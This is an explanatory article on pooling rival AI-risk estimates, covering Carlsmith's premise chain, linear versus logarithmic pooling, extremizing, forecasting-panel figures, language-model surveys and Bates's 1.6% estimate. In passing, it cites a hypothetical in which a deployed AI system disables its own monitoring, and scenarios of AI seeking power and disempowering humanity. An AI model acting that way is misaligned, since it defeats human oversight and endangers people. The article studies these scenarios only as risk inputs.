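# Combining rival models of AI risk into one estimate: pooling, Bayesian model averaging, stacking and worldview weights

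## Why models of AI risk disagree, and what combining them involves

A model of artificial intelligence (AI) risk is an explicit procedure that turns assumptions into the probability of a stated AI catastrophe by a stated date. Researchers and forecasters have produced quite a few, and their estimates range from well under 1% to over 40%. A regulator setting a safety threshold, or a foundation dividing its money between causes, usually wants one figure. Combining models means computing that figure from several of them. Each model gets a weight, which is its share of influence, and the weights sum to one. Statisticians use such methods in fields like weather and economic forecasting, where they can regularly check models against outcomes to judge which to trust. Nobody has observed an AI catastrophe of the size at issue, so applying these methods to AI risk takes some care.

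*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines risk modelling more strictly, as scenario building combined with risk estimation. Scenario building traces the causal steps from a hazard to a harm, and risk estimation attaches a likelihood and a severity to those steps. Under this definition, a panel of forecasters who only report a number is not doing risk modelling. The looser sense is more useful for combining estimates, because a bare forecast has to be weighed against a worked-out causal model whether or not anyone can see the reasoning behind the forecast.

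### Three routes to a probability

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) broke one path to catastrophe into six premises about the world by 2070. The premises concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power (science, strategy, hacking, persuasion), make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power over people would involve. Carlsmith gave each premise a credence, a degree of belief written as a probability, assuming all the earlier premises hold.

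| Premise | Credence | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than flawed ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
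| The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Each credence is conditional on the premises before it, so multiplying them gives the probability that all six premises hold, about 5%. Carlsmith thought it might be fair to add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that do not quite fit the premises. In a May 2022 note, he raised the overall estimate to above 10%.

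A model of this shape is conjunctive, meaning that the disaster requires several conditions at once, so its probability can never exceed that of the least likely condition. The EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a reference page on a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, contrasts Carlsmith's model with one by the AI researcher Nate Soares, in which any of several conditions is enough for catastrophe. Soares's model is disjunctive, and its probability can never fall below that of the most likely condition. In a made-up example, humanity survives only if five safeguards all work, including the developers' training methods and the monitoring of deployed systems. If each safeguard has a 90% chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that all five work is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The risk of catastrophe is then about 41%, even though each safeguard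 is likely to work.

A forecaster can also estimate AI risk without a causal story, by asking how often predictions of this general kind have come true, or how often new technologies have killed people on a vast scale, and treating AI as one more member of the class. Or the forecaster can ask people with good forecasting records for their judgment and take the median answer. Both methods take the outside view, which reasons from similar past cases or track records, whereas the inside view reasons from the causal steps of the case at hand. In practice the two overlap. Carlsmith's credences partly reflect a suspicion that detailed visions of the future tend to be wrong, and a worry that friends and colleagues in the field are mostly people already concerned about AI. Averaging Carlsmith's 5% with an outside-view estimate therefore counts some of the same scepticism twice.

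### Doubt about the inputs and doubt about the form

Carlsmith's estimate is sensitive to its inputs. Replacing the central credences with low-end or high-end ones changes the product to about 1% or about 40%. Carlsmith adds that even the central estimate varies between 1% and 10% depending on mood and on which considerations are salient. One model can therefore produce nearly the whole range of published estimates, and two people who report 1% and 40% may agree completely about how catastrophe would come about.

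Structural uncertainty is doubt about which model has the right form, and varying the inputs doesn't reveal it. With the five safeguards, the risk depends heavily on the model's form, even when each safeguard's probability of failure stays at 10%. If the safeguards fail independently, the risk is 41% when one failure is enough for catastrophe, but one in 100,000 (0.1⁵) when all five must fail because each can cover for the rest. If they share a single weakness, so that either all fail or none do, the risk is 10% under either arrangement.

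The number of steps a modeller divides the problem into also affects the estimate, in a direction that depends on the model's form. People hesitate to assign a probability very close to one, so each extra premise in a conjunctive model tends to lower the total, as Carlsmith acknowledges. When survival requires every safeguard to work, adding safeguards raises the estimated risk. Ten safeguards at 90% each give a risk of 65%, compared with 41% for five. As a check, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is only mildly reassuring, because Carlsmith set out to make the versions agree and was by then used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

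There is a more basic structural problem with the chain, which Carlsmith also states. The full probability of a catastrophe is

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe and all premises true) + P(catastrophe and some premise false)

and the six-premise product covers only the first term. Someone might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, or a system too limited to meet the definition might seek power anyway. The product is therefore a lower bound, given the credences. One could push the credences up to make room for the missing cases, but then the premises would no longer mean what they say.

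Evidence would ordinarily separate good model structures from bad ones, but it has done little of this for AI. Touzet and colleagues give three reasons: there is hardly any historical record, outsiders lack access to the systems, and developers grow the systems by optimisation rather than designing them part by part, so even the developers have no blueprint from which to predict behaviour. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, first published in 2024 and reposted in 2026, concludes that such probabilities should carry little authority with governments because no validated method produced them. That criticism of the methods is right, and it also applies to any average of the estimates they produce. Combining estimates can still make someone state how much each one counts and why, which an official would not learn by picking a single estimate.

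### One event, one date

Averaging two probabilities makes sense only if they refer to the same event. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) describes how the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock addressed vague expert predictions by tying each forecast to an objective measure and a deadline. Estimates of AI risk often have both but still refer to different events.

Three published figures near 10% describe different outcomes, so their average would not be the probability of any one of them. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Experts in a survey that the University of Queensland (2026) announced in June rated 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to turn catastrophic within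 five years, assuming nobody acts to reduce the risk. The survey defined a catastrophe as over a million deaths, over $100 billion in financial losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. Carlsmith's revised figure, also above 10%, is for permanent disempowerment by 2070, which large numbers of people might survive.

Estimates of different outcomes are sometimes partly comparable, because an event that guarantees another cannot be the more probable of the two. Extinction within a decade would include the death of a tenth of humanity by 2050, so someone who gives extinction a probability above 10% must give the broader outcome at least the same probability. Disempowerment and mass death could each happen without the other, so an estimate for one puts no limit on an estimate for the other.

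Two models can also be mismatched because they cover different paths to the same event. Carlsmith, for instance, leaves out scenarios in which AI empowers the wrong people. Suppose power-seeking AI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and human misuse of AI independently has a 10% chance of causing the same catastrophe. The total risk is 1 − 0.95 × 0.90 = 14.5%, which is higher than either figure, whereas any average falls between them. Risks from different paths therefore need to be added, with an allowance for overlap, rather than averaged like rival estimates of the same risk.

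### The current spread

The best recent source of matched estimates is the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In Wave 9 of the survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with proven records in predicting shorter-term events) about a global catastrophe caused by AI. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines such a catastrophe as the death, within five years, of "more than 10% of the people alive at the start" of that period.

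The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' overall medians and introduces a dashboard of forecasts by four leading AI models on a similar question. The superforecasters' medians come from insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article. The summary's expert figures match the institute's.

| Probability of an AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
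|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, median | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Superforecasters, median | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| Experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models, median, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. The experts' median for 2050 differs by a factor of five between the two scenarios, which is more than the gap between experts and superforecasters.

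In the same wave, superforecasters gave a higher probability than experts to a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the median expert 62%. The two groups disagree about whether harm grows from dozens of deaths to hundreds of millions, which is close to the question in Carlsmith's fifth premise. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, some forecasters wrote that they expected warning events to bring protective rules before the toll could reach a tenth of humanity. This looks like a structural disagreement about whether society corrects itself between the early steps and the last one.

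In the institute's earlier tournament, held in 2022, the estimates depended strongly on how the outcome was defined. Big Think's *Will AI kill humanity by 2100?* reports that the median AI expert gave 3% for extinction from AI by 2100 but 12% for the death of a tenth of humanity, while superforecasters gave 0.38% and 2.13%. The panels behind the 12% and the 5% of 2026 had different members, so comparing the two figures can't show whether experts became less worried.

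Taking the median is one way to combine forecasts, but it discards much of the information in them. The four AI models' estimates of the risk by 2050 range from 1.5% to 7.5%, and their median of 6% doesn't show that one is as low as 1.5%. The median of a panel's forecasts also doesn't show whether its members share one view of the risk or hold several incompatible ones.

### Two separate choices

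The published estimates differ in too many ways at once to show what a method of combining does. The three-model example makes this easier to see. It uses three fictional models that estimate the risk of the same catastrophe by the same date. Their numbers are invented, but each model resembles a real type.

| Model | Probability | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step model | 5% | 1 to 19 (0.053) |
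| Many-safeguards model | 40% | 2 to 3 (0.667) |
| Track-record model | 0.5% | 1 to 199 (0.005) |

Odds are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not, so 5% becomes 0.05 / 0.95. For small probabilities, odds and probability are nearly equal. In percentage points, the track-record model (0.5%) and the step-by-step model (5%) are close together, and the many-safeguards model (40%) is far from both. When odds are compared by ratio, the step-by-step model is near the middle, because its odds are about 10 times those of the track-record model, and the odds in the many-safeguards model are about 13 times higher still.

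To combine the three probabilities into one, an analyst has to choose a formula and decide where the weights come from. Linear pooling takes the weighted arithmetic average of the probabilities. With equal weights, it gives (5 + 40 + 0.5) / 3, or 15.2%. Logarithmic pooling averages the logarithms of the odds and converts the result back into a probability. With equal weights, it gives 5.3%. Linear pooling gives nearly the same result if the weights are 20% on the step-by-step model, 10% on the many-safeguards model and 70% on the track-record model: 1 + 4 + 0.35, or about 5.4%. A reader who sees only "about 5%" cannot tell whether the analyst distrusts the model that gives 40% or prefers averaging log odds to averaging probabilities, and these choices call for different objections.

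Supporters of Bayesian model averaging, stacking and worldview weighting disagree largely about how to weight the models, though the methods' names tend to obscure this. Bayesian model averaging is linear pooling in which each weight is the probability that the model is true, given the evidence. Stacking usually pools linearly too, with the weights that make the combined forecast score best on outcomes not used to fit the models. Worldview weighting sets the weights by judgment on whole bundles of assumptions, and most examples of it are also linear. One example is a software version of Carlsmith's argument that lets users balance an inside view against an outside view.

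### Whether the right model is on the list

Assigning any set of weights also involves an assumption about the list of models. Statisticians distinguish three situations, which they label with an M for the set of models.

A list of models is closed (M-closed) if it includes the true model. For AI risk, that would mean that one of the three fictional models describes exactly how catastrophe does or doesn't happen, and we just don't know which one.

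A list is complete (M-complete) if people can conceive of the true model but leave it off the list because they cannot use it. The true model might be, for example, a full model of how every AI developer and government reacts to each accident and to one another. Carlsmith describes feedback loops in which failures prompt recalls, new laws and treaties, and finds them hard to analyse in detail because they involve so many actors.

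With an open list (M-open), nobody can specify the true model. AI might cause a catastrophe through a mechanism no one has thought of yet. Carlsmith raises this doubt from the outside view, arguing that pictures of the future as specific as his usually turn out wrong, often in ways their authors never discussed.

The list of models people combine seems open-ended. As the EA Forum page notes, purely conjunctive and purely disjunctive models are both simplifications, and a real disaster might require either two conditions together or a third alone. An analyst can add that mixed model to the list, and then another, without much reason to think the last one is true. This is a problem if a model's weight is supposed to be the probability that the model is true. If everyone knows that all the models on the list are false, each has probability zero, and weights that sum to one must mean something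 else, unless the analyst reserves some weight for models nobody has written down.

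## Linear and logarithmic pooling: how each rule works

If the first model gives a probability p₁ and has weight w₁, and so on through n models, the linear pool is

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

In the three-model example, with a weight of one third each, P is 15.2%.

If exactly one of the three models is right, this average follows from the law of total probability. When exactly one of several cases must hold, the probability of an event is the sum of each case's probability times the event's probability in that case. Here the cases are that the step-by-step model, the many-safeguards model or the track-record model is right. The calculation is the same for choosing one of three urns at random and drawing a ball from it. If 5%, 40% and 0.5% of the balls in the three urns are red, the chance of drawing red is 15.2%.

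No term in the sum can be negative, so the pooled probability cannot fall below any one model's weight times its estimate. The many-safeguards model has an estimate of 40% and a weight of one third, so the pool would be at least 13.3% even if the other two models gave zero. Someone who finds 13.3% too high has to dispute the 40% or cut that model's weight. Lowering the track-record estimate a hundredfold, from 0.5% to 0.005%, only moves the pool from 15.2% to 15.0%.

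### Averaging log odds

The formula for logarithmic pooling has the same shape, with log odds in place of probabilities:

log(P / (1 − P)) = w₁ log(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) + … + wₙ log(pₙ / (1 − pₙ))

| Model | Probability | Odds | Natural log of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step | 5% | 0.0526 | −2.944 |
| Many-safeguards | 40% | 0.6667 | −0.405 |
| Track-record | 0.5% | 0.0050 | −5.293 |

The three logs add up to −8.643, so their average is −2.881. Undoing the logarithm gives odds of e^(−2.881) = 0.0561, or about 1 to 18. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives a probability of 0.0561 / 1.0561 = 5.3%. Multiplying the three odds and taking the cube root also gives 0.0561, which is why the method is also called the "geometric mean of odds".

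For questions with more than two outcomes, the analyst takes the geometric mean of the models' probabilities for each outcome and then scales the results so that they sum to one. In the example, the geometric means are 0.0464 for catastrophe and 0.8278 for no catastrophe, which sum to 0.8742. Catastrophe's share is 0.0464 / 0.8742, which is again 5.3%.

The two rules often give similar results. In *Opinion Pooling*, Elkin and Pettigrew imagine three epidemiologists who put the chance of eradicating polio by 2030 at 20%, 60% and 70%. Linear pooling gives 50% and logarithmic pooling 48.9%. The results differ more when some of the probabilities are close to zero or one, as estimates of AI catastrophe often are. Lowering the track-record estimate to 0.005% hardly changes the linear pool but reduces the logarithmic pool from 5.3% to 1.2%. People disagree about whether that sensitivity is desirable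 in estimates of AI risk.

If any model gives a probability of zero, the logarithmic pool is also zero, however high the other estimates are and however little weight the model has, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, therefore allow only inputs that give every possibility a probability above zero. Survey answers don't always meet that condition. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, cites a survey in which AI researchers put the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment anywhere from 0% to 100%. When the inputs include both extremes, the pool is undefined. An analyst can replace the zeros with a tiny number, but the result then depends on which number they choose. If the track-record model gave zero, replacing it with one in a million would make the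 pool 0.33%, and replacing it with one in a billion would make it 0.03%.

The logarithm of the odds, or log odds, is a natural scale for evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the event will happen than if it won't. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition, so a person's log odds are their starting log odds plus a term for what they have learned. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) interprets logarithmic pooling as averaging the experts' amounts of evidence. Averaging evidence is different from adding it up, which matters when experts know different things.

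### Updating on new evidence

Suppose an analyst has pooled the three models, and then a deployed AI system disables its own monitoring. Under all three models, such an incident is three times as likely when a catastrophe is coming as when one isn't. The analyst can either update the pooled probability or update each model's probability and pool again.

| Order of work | Linear | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
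| Pool, then update | 34.9% | 14.4% |
| Update each model, then pool | 27.3% | 14.4% |

Logarithmic pooling gives the same answer either way because the incident adds log 3 to every model's log odds, and so to their average. A rule with this property is called externally Bayesian. Genest (1984), in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, defines the property for groups whose members share a likelihood for some data, meaning that they agree on how probable the data are under each possibility. Pooling the members' opinions after they update on the data must give the same result as pooling their earlier opinions and then applying Bayes' rule. Genest proves that, under certain regularity conditions, only logarithmic pooling has this property.

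*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a policy brief that mainly recommends belief and plausibility as alternatives to probability, describes external Bayesianity as meaning that the order of combining experts doesn't matter. That is a separate property, and it doesn't distinguish the two rules. Linear pooling averages probabilities and logarithmic pooling averages log odds, so both give the same answer in any order unless the order changes the experts' final weights, in which case both can give different answers.

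Dietrich and List make a practical argument for Genest's condition, which is that without it, someone who controls when information is disclosed can influence the result. For example, a regulator might have to act if the pooled risk exceeds 30%. With linear pooling and fixed weights, if a developer reveals the monitoring incident before the regulator pools the models, the pooled risk is 27.3% and no action follows. If the developer reveals it afterwards, the pooled risk is 34.9%, which would require action.

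Elkin and Pettigrew doubt, with good reason, that the condition is desirable. In their example, Daniel and Fang are equally expert on horse racing. Daniel thinks a horse called Sugar very probably won yesterday, and Fang thinks this very unlikely. They then learn that Sugar did win. Both update their forecasts for today's race, but the two no longer seem to deserve equal weight, because Daniel's view of yesterday's race was more accurate. Genest's condition does not allow the weights to change in this way.

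Linear pooling fails Genest's condition only when the analyst holds the weights fixed, and the monitoring incident is itself a reason to change them. Elkin and Pettigrew reproduce a 1968 theorem by Howard Raiffa, which shows that pooling first and updating first give the same result if each person's new weight is proportional to their old weight times the probability they gave to the evidence. Suppose the incident had a 30% chance if a catastrophe was coming and a 10% chance otherwise. The incident's probability was then 11% under the step-by-step model, 18% under the many-safeguards model and 10.1% under the track-record model. The equal weights become 28%, 46% and 26%. With those weights, the updated estimates of 13.6%, 66.7% and 1.5% average to 34.9%, the same as pooling first.

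### Splitting and merging outcomes

Linear pooling is also consistent in a way that logarithmic pooling is not. For example, two new models might both imply a 10% risk of catastrophe but differ on the cause.

| | Loss of control | Misuse | No catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 9% | 1% | 90% |
| Model B | 1% | 9% | 90% |
| Linear pool | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| Logarithmic pool | 3.1% | 3.1% | 93.8% |

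If the analyst merges the two causes into one outcome before pooling, both rules give 10%. If the analyst pools first and then adds up the causes, linear pooling still gives 10%, but logarithmic pooling gives 6.25%, which is lower than either model's estimate. The geometric mean of 9% and 1% is 3%, so disagreement about the cause lowers the pooled probability of each cause, and the scaling step raises the probability of "no catastrophe" to make up the difference. Elkin and Pettigrew show a smaller version of the effect with two weather forecasters who agree on the chance of a dry day but disagree about whether rain would be heavy or light.

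Anyone who uses logarithmic pooling on AI risk therefore has to decide how finely to divide the ways a catastrophe could happen. Splitting catastrophe into more causes on which the models disagree can lower its total pooled probability without any new information. Linear pooling avoids this because the pooled probability of an event depends only on the models' probabilities for that event. Dietrich and List report that, with more than two possible outcomes, linear pooling is the only method that has this property and also leaves unanimous opinions unchanged.

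*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) notes that no formula is both externally Bayesian and consistent when outcomes are merged, except the trivial rule of giving one model all the weight. The paper also mentions a criticism of these tests, made by the statistician Dennis Lindley among others, that a pooled probability isn't any single person's belief and so needn't behave like one. This criticism seems fair if the number only summarizes what a panel thinks, but less convincing if a regulator will act on it as though it were a belief.

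*Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) goes further and treats consistency under merging as a flaw in linear pooling. In its example, someone asks two political science professors whether Richard Nixon's legal residence is in New Jersey or California, and whether Nixon is an extraterrestrial. The answers about extraterrestrials show which professor to trust about the residence. A rule that uses only the probabilities for New Jersey and California ignores that information. Similarly, if most of an AI risk model's 40% came from a mechanism that engineers had already ruled out, the breakdown would be a reason to distrust the total. An analyst who pools linearly can still act on this, but only by changing the weights.

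Linear pooling can also mislead when each model covers several causes. Suppose an optimistic model gives misuse and loss of control a 1% chance each, a pessimistic one gives them 40% each, and both models treat the causes as independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 2% in the optimistic model and 64% in the pessimistic one, for an average of 33%. If the analyst instead averages each cause first, getting 20.5% for both, and then combines them as independent, the total is 36.8%. Treating the causes as independent after pooling is a mistake, because one catastrophe would be evidence for the pessimistic model and would therefore make the other more probable. The analyst should calculate the total within each model before averaging.

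### Whether the list has to be complete

The urn argument for linear pooling assumes that exactly one model on the list is right. If there is a 20% chance that all three fictional models are wrong, their weights should add up to 80%. They then contribute 12.1 percentage points to the total, and the rest depends on the probability of catastrophe if all three are wrong, which none of the models provides.

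Earthquake engineers face the same problem when they average rival models of seismic hazard on a "logic tree", where each branch is a model with a weight. The documentation for OpenQuake, a software package for such calculations, reports general agreement that the branches must be mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive, meaning that exactly one of them is right. The meaning of the weights has been in dispute since 2005. Musson (2012), in *On the nature of logic trees in probabilistic seismic hazard assessment*, argues that models are never true, and that a weight is the probability that a model is better than the others considered.

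Musson's interpretation makes sense of the weights without needing a complete list of models, since one of the three fictional models can be the best of the three even if all of them are wrong. But it weakens the case for averaging, because it doesn't show that the weighted average is the probability of catastrophe. To apply the law of total probability, we now need the chance of catastrophe given that the many-safeguards model is the least bad of the three. That chance could be 15% or 60% instead of 40%.

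Logarithmic pooling treats its inputs as opinions, and its formula doesn't include a probability that any of them is true. It can therefore be applied without contradiction to a list that may be incomplete, though the result still depends on which models are listed. Removing the many-safeguards model lowers the logarithmic pool from 5.3% to 1.6% and the linear pool from 15.2% to 2.75%. Neither rule can compensate if nobody has yet thought of the model that best describes the danger.

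### Shared and separate evidence

Both rules take an average, so for a yes-or-no question the result falls between the lowest and highest estimates. This is reasonable if the experts have all seen the same evidence and interpret it differently, but it can be quite wrong if each expert knows something the others don't.

Lohn considers two experts who put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 15% and 20%, and shows that the combined estimate depends on where they got their information. If their assessments are independent evidence, multiplying their odds gives 0.176 × 0.25 = 0.044, a probability of 4.2%. If they have read the same articles and reached different conclusions, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which takes the square root of that product and gives odds of 0.21, a probability of 17.4%.

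The figure of 4.2% also depends on a starting point of 50%. If both experts began at even odds, each has found evidence against catastrophe, and together they have found more of it. With a different shared starting point, the calculation has to avoid counting that starting point twice:

combined odds = (odds of expert 1 × odds of expert 2) / starting odds

| Shared starting probability | Combined probability |
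|---|---|
| 50% | 4.2% |
| 10% | 28.4% |
| 1% | 81.4% |

An expert who has moved from 1% to 15% has found strong evidence for catastrophe, and a second expert with separate evidence of similar strength makes the case much stronger. Dietrich and List represent the starting point with a "calibrating function". They suggest a uniform one, which corresponds to 50% for a yes-or-no question, only where the experts share no background information, and people who study AI risk share some. Nobody has established what their common starting point should be, so multiplying their odds could support almost any conclusion.

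Averaging avoids this problem with the starting point, but it loses some of the evidence. In *Geometric Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg describe two people who want to learn how biased a coin is. One sees 70 heads in 100 tosses, and the other sees 30 heads in a different 100. If they began with the same opinions about the bias and now pool their opinions logarithmically, the result is what one person would believe after seeing 50 heads in 100 tosses. That is the right proportion of heads but only half the data, since together they saw 100 heads in 200 tosses.

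Multiplying keeps all of the data if people pool once, but it counts old tosses again if they pool repeatedly. In a second example, one person sees heads and then tails while the other sees tails twice, and they multiply their opinions after each toss. They end up as if they had seen two heads in six tosses, when they have seen one in four. People who forecast AI risk read one another's estimates, revise their own and publish again, so they risk counting the same argument several times. This is a good reason to prefer averaging, even though averaging loses some evidence.

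### Extremizing

Extremizing, which falls between averaging and multiplying, pushes a pooled probability away from 50%, usually by multiplying its log odds by a factor greater than one. A factor of 1.5 lowers the 5.3% in the three-model example to 1.3%. A factor of 3 lowers it to 0.018%, the same result as multiplying the three models' odds together, which treats them as independent evidence and assumes a prior of 50%.

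*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains the idea with a coin whose chance of landing heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Two experts start at 1/2 for heads on tomorrow's toss. Each then sees one practice toss land heads and moves to 2/3. Both pooling rules give 2/3, which is correct if the experts saw the same toss. If they saw different tosses, the coin has landed heads twice and the correct answer is 3/4. The less the experts' information overlaps, the more the pooled estimate should be extremized. In a similar example in *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015), the best estimate moves from 2/3 to 4/5 as the overlap shrinks.

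Extremizing has generally improved averages of human forecasts. But according to *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014), the average forecast of a team of superforecasters often needs little or no extremizing. These forecasters already know a great deal and work in groups, so teammates have mostly seen the same information.

There are two reasons to be wary of extremizing estimates of AI risk. The people and models behind the estimates draw heavily on the same arguments and public evidence, and extremizing can move an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose two forecasters both started at 1%, and each found separate evidence that raised their estimate to 5%. Their combined evidence supports 21.5%. Extremizing 5% by a factor of 2 gives 0.28%, nearly 80 times too low, because the standard formula treats any figure below 50% as evidence that the event won't happen.

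### Agreement among 241 language models

AI systems can now supply forecasts in bulk, which makes overlap a pressing problem. In November 2026 Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers how probable it is that future AI advances will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The question has no deadline, so the answers are not directly comparable with forecasts for 2050 or 2100.

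| | Mean | Median | Middle 90% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 241 language models | 10.2% | 10.0% | 3.5% to 15.8% |
| 1,321 AI researchers | 16.2% | 5% | 0% to 70% |

The models' close agreement is weak evidence that 10% is about right. Kauk warns that their answers are not independent judgments and probably echo their training data, which includes published polls of experts. In 18% of their explanations, the models mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Newer models' estimates were closer to one another than older models' were, but no higher or lower overall. The closer agreement may only mean that newer models share more training data.

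More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, and this pattern is harder to attribute to copying. For a typical model, the estimate rose from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. Kauk treats this as an association, with price as an imperfect proxy for capability. It doesn't show that the more capable models have information about the risk that the others lack.

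Treating the 241 answers as independent evidence gives absurd results. If all of them are 10% and the shared starting point is 50%, multiplying the odds gives a probability of catastrophe of about 1 in 10²³⁰. If the starting point is 5%, the same answers give a probability of practically 100%.

A standard formula from survey statistics gives a better estimate of how much information such a crowd provides. If n estimates have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. The 241 models would count as about ten independent forecasters if the correlation were 0.1, and as about two if it were 0.5. Nobody can measure the correlation for AI catastrophe, because that would require knowing the right answer.

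Language models' errors look highly correlated on questions with known answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites research in which more capable models had more strongly correlated errors. If that holds for risk forecasts too, pooling better models won't necessarily produce a more accurate forecast.

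Disagreement doesn't prove independence either. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, distinguishes spread among estimates from the weakly correlated errors that could make a crowd of language models useful. The AI researchers' answers vary widely, but they could still all be too high or too low for the same reason. Human forecasts may also become less independent as people turn to AI for advice. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes AI assistance as a new kind of social influence, in which many people privately consult the same source.

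Overlap also affects plain averages through the weights. If an analyst adds the 241 language models to the three fictional models and gives all 244 equal weight, the linear pool is 10.3%, and the original three have little effect. If the analyst instead counts the language models as a single fourth entry at 10.2%, the pool is 13.9%. Neither pooling formula corrects for near-duplicates, so the analyst has to do so when setting the weights.

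## The dispute over averaging probabilities or odds

In 2022 the health economist Alex Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1.6% by averaging log odds. Averaging probabilities from the same data would have given 9.7%. Bates wrote the essay for a contest in which the Future Fund, a philanthropy, invited challenges to its own estimate of 15%. The fund regarded a move below 7% or above 35% as a major change, so only the log-odds figure was low enough to qualify. Open Philanthropy, another funder, gave the essay a third prize of $25,000 in 2023, but noted that its judges didn't endorse every argument in the winning entries.

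### How the survey produced 1.6%

Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities that discuss AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. Bates adapted the questions from Carlsmith's chain of premises. They assumed that someone invents artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that roughly matches people in all areas, and set no deadline. They also separated disasters that a person deliberately orders from those in which an AI is out of control.

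| Step, assuming the earlier ones hold | Average answer |
|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| AGI meets situations that let it do great damage | 85.1% |
| AGI goes on to disempower nearly all of humanity permanently | 57.0% |
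| That is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |
| All six steps (product) | 18.7% |

Each average in the table is a geometric mean of odds. To keep the log odds finite, Bates changed answers of 0% and 100% to 1% and 99%.

Bates thought the 18.7% was misleading because it doesn't show how much the respondents disagreed. Bates followed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used in 2018 to estimate the number of alien civilisations, which also required multiplying a string of very uncertain factors. Bates picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps, multiplied the answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times. One low answer makes the product small, however high the others are. For example, four answers of 60%, one of 10% and one of 100% multiply to 1.3%.

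Just over half of the 5,000 products were below 3%, while about one in 20 was 50% or higher. The arithmetic mean of all 5,000 was 9.7%. Their geometric mean of odds was 1.6%, which Bates used as the headline figure.

### Betting on possible worlds

Bates treated each product as the risk in a world we might be living in, and concluded that we probably live in a low-risk one. If so, the overall risk is the arithmetic mean of the products, for the same reason as in the urn example. In 7.6% of the simulated worlds, the risk was above 35%. Those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or about 2.7%, so the overall risk can't be 1.6%.

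The same mistake would cost a gambler money. Suppose a player wins if two coins both land heads. One coin is fair, and the other lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, with equal probability. The chance of winning is then either 1% or 49%. If the second coin is chosen afresh each game, the player wins 25% of games in the long run, which is the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a probability of only 9.0%. If a win pays $80 and a loss costs $20, the player gains $5 a game on average, but someone who used the 9.0% figure would expect to lose $11 a game and turn the bet down.

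The comparison with aliens doesn't justify the lower figure. Suppose a coin toss decided whether the universe contains 10 billion other civilisations or none. The average is 5 billion, yet finding none would not be surprising, because the average number of civilisations is different from the probability that there are any. In the AI case, the quantity to average is already a probability. Ted Sanders raised this objection in the comments on *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023), then softened it when he realised that Bates was pooling survey answers. Another commenter, Zach Stein-Perlman, thought the headline figure should have been 9.7%.

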